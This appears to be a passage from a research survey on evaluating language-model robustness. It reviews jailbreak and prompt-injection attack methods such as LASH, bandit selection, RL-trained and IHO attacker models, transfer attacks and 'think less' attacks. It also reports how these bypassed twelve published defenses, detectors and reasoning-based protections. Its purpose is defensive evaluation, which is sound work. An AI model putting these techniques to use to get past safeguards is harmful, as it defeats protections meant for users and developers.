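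LASH uses evolutionary search to combine other attacks. Nafi and colleagues briefly ran PAIR and two related attacks to get a few weak jailbreaks for each request. They gave each jailbreak a weight, and a language model blended the jailbreaks into one prompt according to those weights. The search mutated only the weights, kept those whose prompts got the best judge scores, and repeated. The attacker therefore searches over a handful of numbers instead of all possible text, although a small change in a weight may not produce a small change in the prompt.

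LASH succeeded on an average of 74.5% of requests across six models, with about 30 queries per request. The best of the other attacks averaged 40.7%. GPT-4o-mini both guided LASH and judged whether its attacks succeeded, which may have favored LASH. The choice of measure mattered even more for PAIR. Its average was 52% when Nafi and colleagues counted every reply without refusal phrases, but 27.5% when the judge also had to find the answer harmful.

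### When success or failure is enough

A yes-or-no answer gives too little information to guide a search for one new jailbreak, but an attacker can combine such answers from many requests. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) start from 70 known jailbreaks and learn which ones work on a given model. They treat this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must choose which slot machines to play while still learning what each pays.

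One algorithm for choosing among jailbreaks, EXP3, gives each a probability, draws one for each request and observes only whether that one worked. It then credits the jailbreak with the result divided by its probability of being chosen. With 70 equally likely jailbreaks, one success counts as 70. Since the algorithm tries each jailbreak in only one of 70 requests on average, its expected credit per request equals its true success rate, and rarely tried jailbreaks aren't at a disadvantage. The algorithm gradually shifts probability toward jailbreaks with more credit.

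Testing all 70 jailbreaks on the 9,036 requests in the training set would take 632,520 queries for each model, while a single pass with one jailbreak per request takes 9,036. Shukla and colleagues report average success rates of up to 97% over 15 open models. The method saves queries by not searching for new jailbreaks, which means it can't expose a weakness that none of the 70 exploits.

### Training the attacker

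Unlike the attacks described so far, reinforcement learning attacks change the attacker model's weights. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, each session has five rounds. In each round, an attacker model with no safety training writes a candidate and receives the target's reply and a score, which it can use in the next attempt. The session's result is the best of the five scores. The attack runs many sessions for each request and adjusts the attacker's weights to make behavior from the better sessions more likely. The attacker model also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense, which makes the attack adaptive.

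Against one defense, every early candidate failed with a uniformly low score. Midway through training, a few candidates got partly past the defense, and the attacker quickly refined them into a reliable attack. An evaluator who had stopped while the scores were still low would have recorded the defense as robust. Against other defenses, the scores rose gradually.

This attack needs more access than a typical outsider has. For the two jailbreak defenses, the score combined a safety classifier's output with the probability that the target would produce a chosen harmful text. An attacker who sees only the target's replies can't compute that probability.

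IHO uses only the replies. Its attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens and can take account of the text on both sides of a gap. Let θ be the attacker's weights, b a harmful request, y the target's reply to a prompt that the attacker writes for b, and h(b, y) the judge's score from 0 to 1. In *All you need to break LLMs*, the goal is to find the θ that gives the highest average score over n training requests:

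$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[h(b_i, y)\right]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the prompts that the attacker might write for request bᵢ and the replies that the target might give.

The attacker can't differentiate this through the target's sampled reply, so IHO converts the scores into preferences. In each cycle, the attacker writes many prompts, the target answers them and the judge scores the answers. For each request, IHO pairs prompts that scored high, p⁺, with prompts that scored low, p⁻. It then trains the attacker with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers also use to train ordinary chatbots on human preferences. The method compares the attacker in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let r(p) be the logarithm of the probability that the attacker in training gives prompt p, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives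 it. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\left(r(p^+) - r(p^-)\right)\right)$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constant β controls how strongly the training holds the attacker to the original.

At the start, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better prompt and halves that of the worse one. The logarithms become 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of 1.39. With β = 1, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. This training uses the attacker's gradient, so it makes no difference whether the target's gradients are masked or a detector stands between the target and the user.

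Training on pairs lets IHO reuse each reply many times without querying the target again. The next cycle starts with a better attacker, which may get partial successes on requests where the first one got none. This requires a judge that gives partial credit. If the judge returned only 0 or 1, attempts on a request the attacker hadn't yet broken would all score 0, leaving it no preferences to learn from.

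The table gives success rates in percent on the 60 training requests, with 512 attempts per request. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, and the comparison used it as published. Developers trained the last two targets on adversarial changes to the models' internal representations (LAT) or token embeddings (CAT).

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Repeated sampling | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO before training | IHO |
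|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 68 | 45 | 85 | 57 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 | 83 | 50 | 92 | 68 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | – | 22 | 10 | 38 | 33 | 55 |
| LAT | 10 | 5 | 0 | 22 | 17 | 55 |
| CAT | 2 | 15 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 57 |

The choice of attack matters little on the undefended Qwen models, where several attacks reach similar results, but it determines whether the defended models appear robust. GCG, PAIR and repeated sampling each succeed on at most 15% of requests to CAT. An evaluator who used PAIR and repeated sampling as the gradient-free check would have found no sign that CAT was much weaker than it appeared under GCG.

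IHO also succeeded on 40 requests it hadn't trained on, 45% of the time against LAT, 53% against CAT and 65% against the Qwen model with a detector. The gains over the untrained attacker did not depend entirely on the judge that guided the training. When the HarmBench judge scored attacks on the same 40 requests, training raised success from 33% to 53% against LAT and from 28% to 53% against CAT, while success against undefended Llama-3-8B stayed at 88%.

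### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test of published defenses so far, attacking 12 of them. Some of these defenses target jailbreaks, but most target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or web page. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of attack prompts or general-purpose attacks with small budgets.

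For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose from four kinds of attack: gradient-based, reinforcement-learning, evolutionary-search and human. The table shows the result of the main automated attack on each defense.

| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Search | over 95% |
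| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to derail harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for models that use tools | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 94% |
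| Model Armor | Detects suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that the input doesn't stop a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

The attack on MELON succeeded more often when the model writing the injections knew how the defense worked. MELON runs the target model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one on the second run, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. Without a description of the defense, the search found by chance injections that worked only on the first run in 76% of cases. Once Nasr and colleagues described the defense to the model that wrote the variants, it soon found a way to make its instructions depend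 on the task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues tested the prompt-injection defenses with several underlying models and tested the same models without a defense, so readers can separate the defense's contribution from the model's. The "fixed" columns give the success rate of a standard injection that never changes. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
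|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON stopped the fixed attack completely but lowered the search's success rate by only 11 points. Masked image classifiers show a similar pattern, where a defense stops one attack and barely affects another. The cause here is different, since neither attack uses gradients. MELON stopped the one injection that everyone tests with, but most others still worked. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed even without a defense, so it could not have shown whether any defense helped.

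GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the high success rates. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break it too, but they did not test this. PIGuard's figures were lower, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix the model's plan before it reads any outside text. In most of the test scenarios an injection can't change such a plan, so the attack would fail by design. The twelve results therefore apply only to defenses that try to make a model recognize or ignore bad text.

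The attacker's score can also be misleading. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase so often that the model was likely to echo it, which earned a high score without revealing much about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked results by hand to exclude such cases.

### Human attackers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The human attackers and the automated search were compared on 29 scenarios, each with the same task, model and defense for both. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

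The comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and it counted as a success if any one of them succeeded, while the search ran only once. The search's results also varied a good deal between runs, so running it several times would probably have produced successes on more scenarios. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

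The 100% is useful to an evaluator mainly as a check on the search. Every scenario had a working attack, so the scenarios serve the same purpose as planted adversarial examples, and the search missed almost a third of them. When this search fails on a new defense, a working attack may well still exist. Longer runs would probably not fix this, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Separate runs from new starting points may help more, as they did for PGD.

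### Suffixes from other models

Zou and colleagues also reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes found on open models worked on closed ones. Attackers could therefore use gradients from an open model to attack one whose weights they couldn't see. Andriushchenko and colleagues collect later evaluations of closed models, in which transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 4% of requests to Claude 2.0.

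Later work has been less favorable to transfer attacks. *All you need to break LLMs* cites Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, for the finding that gradient-based attacks generally transfer poorly. Its own tests include AmpleGCG, an existing model trained to generate suffixes like GCG's. With 512 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 23% of the training requests to Qwen2.5-7B, 2% of those to Llama-3-8B, and none of those to the five defended targets.

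Transfer between particular models can still be very effective. Anthropic's Claude models did not return token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run random search on them. Instead, they used prompts with suffixes optimized on GPT-4 and tried each prompt several times. These succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1. The prompts also contained the hand-written template, so the suffixes may not fully account for the successes.

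The two models on which transfer failed were still vulnerable. Anthropic's interface at the time let users write the beginning of the model's answer, and an attack that used this feature was judged successful on every request to both models, although about 20% of the successes on Claude 2.1 were errors by the judge. A transfer test alone would have ranked Claude 3 Opus far above Claude 3 Sonnet, even though another attack succeeded on every request to both.

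### Attacker models from other targets

A trained attacker model can transfer better than a fixed suffix because it writes a new prompt for each request. *All you need to break LLMs* trained IHO attackers on one target, then used them on other targets with new requests. The attackers transferred well between models of similar robustness. An attacker trained on one robust model often worked on another, which suggests that different defenses leave some of the same weaknesses. An attacker trained on the open model Qwen2.5-32B also worked on a commercial reasoning model.

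When the two models differed greatly in robustness, attackers trained on the weaker model failed against the stronger one, as expected, but attackers trained on the stronger model also did worse against the weaker one. Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern in images, where robust surrogates helped against robust targets and hurt against an undefended one.

One possible reason is that an attacker trained against a well-defended model learns to ask milder questions. In a side experiment, *All you need to break LLMs* used IHO to train PAIR's attacker model. Against Circuit Breakers, the average harm score on the training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31, yet fewer answers passed the threshold for success. The paper suggests that the attacker's questions had become milder, so the target answered more often but less harmfully. Such an attacker would get less harmful answers from a model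 that would have answered the original questions.

For image classifiers, a good surrogate shares most of the target's weights or was at least trained the same way. An evaluator of a closed model usually knows neither its weights nor its training, and has to guess which open model is about as robust. A successful transfer attack shows that the target is vulnerable whichever surrogate was used, but a failed one could mean either that the target is robust or that the surrogate was badly chosen.

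### An AutoAttack for language models?

Evaluations of image defenses became easier to compare once researchers could run AutoAttack on all of them. *All you need to break LLMs* presents IHO as a step toward a similar standard for jailbreaks. IHO has some of the properties such a standard needs. It uses only the target model's replies, runs unchanged on a model with a detector, and doesn't require anyone to write templates for each new defense. It was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on seven of the eight open targets in the comparison on training requests.

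But AutoAttack combines four attacks and works because each covers failures of the others, whereas IHO is a single attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, Jailbreak-R1 did better than IHO on the training requests, and other studies suggest that such reversals are common. Nafi and colleagues compared LASH with four black-box attacks, and each was the best of the four on at least one of six models. LASH itself lost narrowly to one of them on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no single method that worked well enough on all their targets, and Shukla and colleagues found that the best of their 70 jailbreaks depended on the model.

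IHO also has to train again for each target whose robustness differs much from that of earlier targets, which takes tens of thousands of queries. AutoAttack needs no training, and it can check its successes against the correct label, whereas a jailbreak attack depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

The evidence is also more limited. IHO's main comparison covers 100 requests and eight open targets, the largest with 32 billion parameters, while Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on dozens of published models. IHO's comparison doesn't include the reinforcement learning attack of Nasr and colleagues, whose code isn't public. *All you need to break LLMs* nevertheless uses the published figures to rate that attack above IHO for the harmfulness of its results.

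A standard attack may also stop being a useful test once developers train against it. R2D2 resisted GCG, but a template with a different structure jailbroke it. For similar reasons, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own automated attacks as a target for defenses.

The objections are much less serious if IHO is used as a minimum test of a defense rather than a final verdict, and a minimum test is all that Croce and Hein claimed AutoAttack to be. A defense with reported attack success rates near zero under GCG and PAIR should at least withstand IHO. To come closer to AutoAttack, an evaluator could run IHO alongside random search, an evolutionary attack and a transferred attacker model, and count a request as safe only if all four fail on it. That would still leave out human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario where the search by Nasr and colleagues failed.

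## Longer reasoning under query and transfer attacks

The developer or user of a reasoning model can often choose its reasoning effort, the amount of computation it spends before it answers. Several studies have found that attacks succeed less often at higher effort. The model may really be harder to fool, since it has more time to notice an attack and apply its rules. But the attacks may also have become worse at finding the inputs that still fool it, for example because longer reasoning makes the answer harder to predict or steer.

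To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to repeat the search at every effort level, because other prompts may still work at high effort even if the ones that worked at low effort fail. The attack should also succeed at low effort. If it fails at every level, the evaluator can't learn anything about the effect of reasoning.

### An attacker model with 25 attempts

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the reasoning effort of two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested, and they describe their results as initial evidence.

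Most of their tasks have an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model receives a math problem and a block of text it is instructed to ignore. The attacker writes this text to make the model give a particular wrong answer (42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven). Anyone can check whether the attack worked, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

The attacker was a smaller reasoning model running in a loop. After each failure, it received a description of the target's behavior, reasoned about what had gone wrong and wrote a new attack. It stopped when an attack worked or after 25 attempts. The loop resembles PAIR but doesn't restrict the attacker to particular jailbreak strategies. As the target's reasoning effort rose, the attacker succeeded less often on the math problems and on a set of clear-cut rules the target was supposed to follow.

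Fixed attacks showed the same trend. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the block with many examples of problems answered the way the attacker wants. More examples raised the success rate, but for any given number of examples, the rate fell toward zero as reasoning effort rose. Instructions hidden in a web page also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

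These results are fairly consistent with real robustness, because the attacks worked at low effort and the attacker model could adapt to each effort level. But 25 attempts is few, and even 90 attempts with PAIR had failed to find the weaknesses that IHO found in Circuit Breakers.

An attack's low success rate does not always mean the model is robust. In one exception to the usual trend, the attacker tried to make the model output the correct answer multiplied by seven. The many-shot attack failed at the lowest reasoning effort, succeeded more often with a little more reasoning, and then succeeded less often as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think that at the lowest effort the model lacked the computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

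### Why harmful requests were different

On harmful requests, Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that more reasoning helped against the attacker model. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort.

They attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the target's policies. The attacker could ask anything that might produce information relevant to the original request. Early on, it usually tried removing the harmful purpose, which left a general question about a topic with both harmful and legitimate uses. The target could often answer that question without breaking its policies. The judge, StrongREJECT, then compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted the attack as a success. Longer reasoning gives the target no grounds to refuse a question that its policies allow it to answer.

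The judge may have counted some acceptable answers as successful attacks. In a related test that put requests in the past tense, it marked a general account of how people have plagiarized academic work as harmful help, although Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in it. They don't report how many of the attacker model's successes broke the target's policies. The flat success rate could therefore mean that reasoning doesn't help with harmful requests, or that the judge was measuring something other than policy violations.

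More reasoning did help against known jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 of them to each of 60 harmful requests and averaged the safety scores of the worst tenth of the replies. This average rose almost steadily with reasoning effort. An evaluator who ran only this fixed list would have missed that the benefit disappeared when the attacker could write its own prompts. A weak attack produces this pattern, although the two tests also define success differently.

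### Soft tokens

A gradient attack on a reasoning model has to deal with reasoning that the model samples anew each time. Zaremba and colleagues handled this with soft tokens, freely chosen embeddings like those in the white-box attack on Circuit Breakers. Their attack works as follows:

1. Divide the math problems into a training set and a test set. Sample the model's reasoning on the training problems at several effort levels.
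2. Keep each sample of reasoning fixed and follow it with the attacker's wrong answer.
3. Use gradient descent to find soft tokens that make this whole text as probable as possible.
4. Insert the finished soft tokens into the test problems, let the model reason afresh at each effort level, and count the wrong answers.

For training problem xᵢ with sampled reasoning rᵢ and wrong answer ãᵢ, the attack looks for soft tokens s that maximize

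$$\sum_i \left[\log p(r_i \mid x_i, s) + \log p(\tilde{a}_i \mid x_i, s, r_i)\right]$$

Because the reasoning is fixed, the attacker can compute the gradient without differentiating through the sampling. The same soft tokens have to work on unseen problems, with reasoning that the model hasn't yet generated.

More reasoning helped the model on nearly all the tasks. The attack worked best when the problem was fairly hard and the attacker's goal was easy. With no limit on the embeddings, however, a few soft tokens raised the attack's success rate to close to 100%. Some of these embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary ones.

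Zaremba and colleagues therefore tested a version that shrinks the soft tokens back to the average length of a real token's embedding every few steps. Reasoning helped against this version too, though attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at the effort levels they tested. They are less confident that this version is as strong as it could be, because limiting the length makes the optimization harder.

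The objective itself may also make the attack more likely to fail when the reasoning is long. Suppose the objective weights every token equally, and some soft tokens raise the log-probability of the wrong answer from −10 to nearly 0 but lower that of each reasoning token by 0.005. Over 100 reasoning tokens, the total reduction is 0.5, which is less than the gain of nearly 10, so the attack accepts the soft tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, the reduction is 50, so the attack rejects them even though they would have produced the wrong answer. An attack whose objective allowed the reasoning to change might find them.

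The drop in success could therefore come from a more robust model or from a harder optimization problem, and this experiment doesn't show which. The high success rate of unlimited soft tokens doesn't resolve this either, because users can't type soft tokens.

### Human attackers at five effort levels

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, trying to get content that its policies forbid. The attackers didn't know which level they faced, and the order was random. They continued until they had 20 working prompts for each level. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other four levels, so they tested each level with 80 prompts that had worked at other levels.

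| Reasoning effort | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The direct attacks are the best evidence in the study that reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak, because people can adapt their approach to each effort level. The average number of attempts doubled from the lowest effort to the highest, so the success rate per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%. But each average comes from only 20 successes. If every attempt at a level has the same chance of working, the difference between the lowest and highest levels is about twice its standard error. The three middle levels are too close together to rank.

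Under the same assumption, more reasoning would slow attackers down but not stop them. With 25 attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once 91% of the time at the lowest effort and 68% at the highest. With 100 attempts, the chance would be about 99% even at the highest effort.

The second row of results is a transfer test with an unusually good surrogate, because the model has the same weights at every level. Attack success fell from 36% to 19%, but the top three levels differed by only one or two prompts. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because the lowest level was tested on prompts that had succeeded against the four higher levels, and the highest on prompts that had succeeded against the four lower ones. If higher levels are more robust, the prompts that succeed against them are likely to be stronger.

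Some of the failures may also be due to chance, because the model samples its reply and a prompt that worked once could fail a second time at the same effort. Zaremba and colleagues do not report a success rate for prompts repeated at their original effort level. That rate would have shown how much of the drop came from the change in effort.

If high reasoning effort only hid the model's weaknesses from direct attacks, attackers might need fewer attempts if they found prompts at lower effort levels and transferred them to the highest. People needed about 15 attempts, on average, to find a prompt that worked at one of the four lower levels. With a 19% transfer rate, each success at the highest level would take about 78 attempts at lower levels plus five at the highest. A direct attack took 22.6, so this comparison shows no sign of hidden weaknesses. Transfer would still be better for an attacker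 who needs to limit only queries at the highest level, since it takes about five of them instead of 22.6.

### Attacks on the length of the reasoning

If longer reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to shorten that reasoning, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "think less" attack. They combined a prompt that human testers had found with a many-shot attack of 64 examples. The combination greatly reduced o1-mini's reasoning and raised the attack's success rate, but it had less effect on o1-preview, where other prompts might have worked better. The developer could monitor for unusually short reasoning to detect such attacks.

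Their other attacks mostly did not work this way, since the amount of reasoning usually stayed about the same under attack and sometimes increased.

At every requested effort except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on a typical case. Zaremba and colleagues found the model stuck in unproductive loops in these cases, and their attacker model sometimes distracted the target with irrelevant work. Requesting more effort therefore helps on average, but not in every reply. An evaluator who grouped replies by actual length instead of requested effort could reach a different conclusion about whether reasoning helps.

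### Images transferred from attacks on Bard

Zaremba and colleagues tested reasoning on a harder case, adversarial images. They showed o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, the 200 pictures in the Attack-Bard set. Other researchers had altered these pictures to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, using several surrogate models and a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255.

More reasoning effort improved o1-v's accuracy only slightly, even though the attack was fairly weak. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack's success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest effort shown. The model also got better at classifying the unaltered images, so some of that drop may have nothing to do with the attack. The images were not designed for o1-v, so an attack that used its gradients would probably have succeeded more often.

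McDonald and colleagues explain this with their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which states that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can't apply its rules to an altered image if it can't make sense of the image. In one example, a model without adversarial training described an altered picture of a water bird as a person swimming. Another model, reasoning from that description, could not recover the correct label.

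They tested the hypothesis on three related models that can read images and had different amounts of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent on the Attack-Bard images, with 30 possible labels. For the last column, they asked the model to describe the image before choosing a label.

| Model | Adversarial training | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0 | 44.5 |
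| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0 | 73.0 |

The gains grow with the amount of adversarial training, as the hypothesis predicts, but the differences between them are small. McDonald and colleagues count only gains that are significant at the 1% level, which includes the second model's 9.5 points but not the first model's 6.5, a difference of only six images. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points on a harder version with 1,000 labels, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

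Their results for InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model, are more relevant to o1. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved its accuracy on the altered images only after they adversarially trained the part of the network that processes images.

They also ran white-box PGD attacks to make the three LLaVA models misdescribe an object, for example by calling a ball a cube. Since these models don't produce long reasoning, the extra computation came from repeating a security instruction in the prompt up to five times. At a perturbation limit of 64/255, this raised the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded from 6.2 to 7.4 on LLaVA-v1.5, from 6.7 to 9.2 on FARE and from 25.4 to 63.2 on Delta2. FARE's average rose more at 16/255, from 18.8 to 27.2, while Delta2 withstood all 100 steps with or without the instruction.

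These figures fit the hypothesis, but the number of steps is an ambiguous measure because masked gradients also slow PGD down. McDonald and colleagues don't compare PGD with a gradient-free attack. They do show that the attack on Delta2 had to draw a more convincing cube when the prompt contained the instruction, which suggests real robustness. But Zhang and colleagues had already shown, with "Ensemble everything everywhere", that interpretable changes don't guarantee robustness.

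### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini from users, but users can read the reasoning of many open models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models with limits of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a model reached the limit, they made it answer. If it began to stop before the limit, they added a word that prompted it to continue.

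In the first evaluation, which counted only final answers, longer reasoning helped against instructions hidden in a document. The open model QwQ-32B ignored these about 35% of the time at the shortest reasoning limit and 75% at the longest. Longer reasoning also helped the model keep a secret contained in its prompt, raising its success rate from about 60% to 80%. The models' refusal rates on harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every limit.

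The gains Wu and colleagues found from longer reasoning match what Zaremba and colleagues found on the o1 models. Wu and colleagues explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the document, so the models had a clear rule to apply as they reasoned longer, whereas the line between harmful and acceptable requests is less clear. But Wu and colleagues used simple, fixed attacks, so the gains could disappear against an attacker who adapts.

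The results reversed when Wu and colleagues counted malicious text in the reasoning as a success for the attacker. Against hidden instructions, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%. If every token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one token does grows with length, as it would with repeated attempts, from about 1% for 100 tokens to 80% for 16,000.

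Part of the reversal comes from how Wu and colleagues measure robustness. Adding text cannot remove malicious text that is already there, so by this measure robustness can only stay the same or fall as the reasoning gets longer. They note that malicious text in the reasoning matters little for hidden instructions, since the attacker usually wants to change the final answer. But a secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer contains. The result shows that longer reasoning creates more places for a failure, but it does not show that the final answers are easier to attack.

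Visible reasoning could also help a query attacker the way scores help the Square Attack. If the model refuses but its reasoning shows which phrase caused the refusal, the attacker knows what to change. Wu and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. In a contest that Wu and colleagues cite, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools can also act while they are still reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this with Phi-4-reasoning, a small open model from Microsoft, and found that the rate at which it avoided unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

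### A trained attacker against GLM-5.3-Flash

The strongest attack on a reasoning model among these studies is IHO, which trains an attacker model on a judge's scores. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports a test of IHO on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model that its developer serves behind an undisclosed detector. The team first considered OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended the team's account during early experiments, even though the team had research access for this kind of testing.

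Each attacker had 128 attempts per request, and StrongREJECT judged the replies.

| Attacker | Success on GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|
| IHO trained on Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5% |
| IHO trained on GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.0% |
| IHO's attacker before training | 27.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 22.5% |

An evaluator with only the two weaker attackers would have seen attacks fail on about three quarters of the requests, and might have credited the model's reasoning or its detector. Those failures are consistent with weak attacks, because both trained attackers succeeded on most requests. Human labels later lowered the success rates the judge had given, but the trained attackers still succeeded much more often than the untrained one.

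In *All you need to break LLMs*, an attacker trained against Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better on GLM-5.3-Flash than one trained against GLM-5.3-Flash itself. For image classifiers, such a result suggests that the direct attack was too weak. The paper similarly explains that Qwen2.5-32B gave more harmful answers early in training than GLM-5.3-Flash did, so its attacker had more successes to learn from. However, the percentages are consistent with 37 and 34 successes on 40 held-out requests, and a difference of three requests could easily be chance.

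The test can't show how reasoning affects robustness because it ran GLM-5.3-Flash only at low reasoning effort. The same attackers might have done worse at higher effort. When the service blocked a request, the test recorded an empty reply, so the success rates don't separate the model's own refusals from the detector's blocks. The result still shows that a reasoning model with a detector can fail against an attacker trained on a model that doesn't reason at length.

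### System cards from 2026

Developers now publish some attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most useful here are Anthropic's results on prompt injection, some of which cover its models with extended thinking both on and off.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives figures from the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. With thinking on and no added safeguards, 31.5% of prompt injection attempts succeeded against the model in a web browser. Safeguards cut this to 0.5%. With thinking off, and apparently with safeguards on, no attempt succeeded in any of 129 test environments.

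*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, covers models that operate a computer. The figures in the table are all success rates for single attempts.

| Model | Task | Thinking on | Thinking off or standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Web browser | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | Computer use | 0.43% | 0.39% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | 12.0% | 14.4% |

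With thinking, attacks succeeded slightly more often on two of the models and less often on the third, but none of the differences is large. The choice of model mattered far more. The attack success rate for Sonnet 4.6 was about 30 times that for Mythos Preview in both modes.

The success rate for a single attempt can also be much lower than the rate after repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, which covers up to 200 attempts on a system with a graphical interface and extended thinking. Without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. Extended thinking didn't prevent repeated attacks from working, but these figures include no comparison with thinking turned off.

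Such a comparison would need its own measurements, because the success rate for a single attempt doesn't determine the rate over many attempts. Two articles in The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and an earlier one, show how the number of attempts matters. The earlier article reports that 4.7% of single attacks succeeded in tests of Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Two reasoning modes with the same single-attempt rate could therefore differ widely after 100 attempts if one fails occasionally in every scenario and the other fails often in a few.

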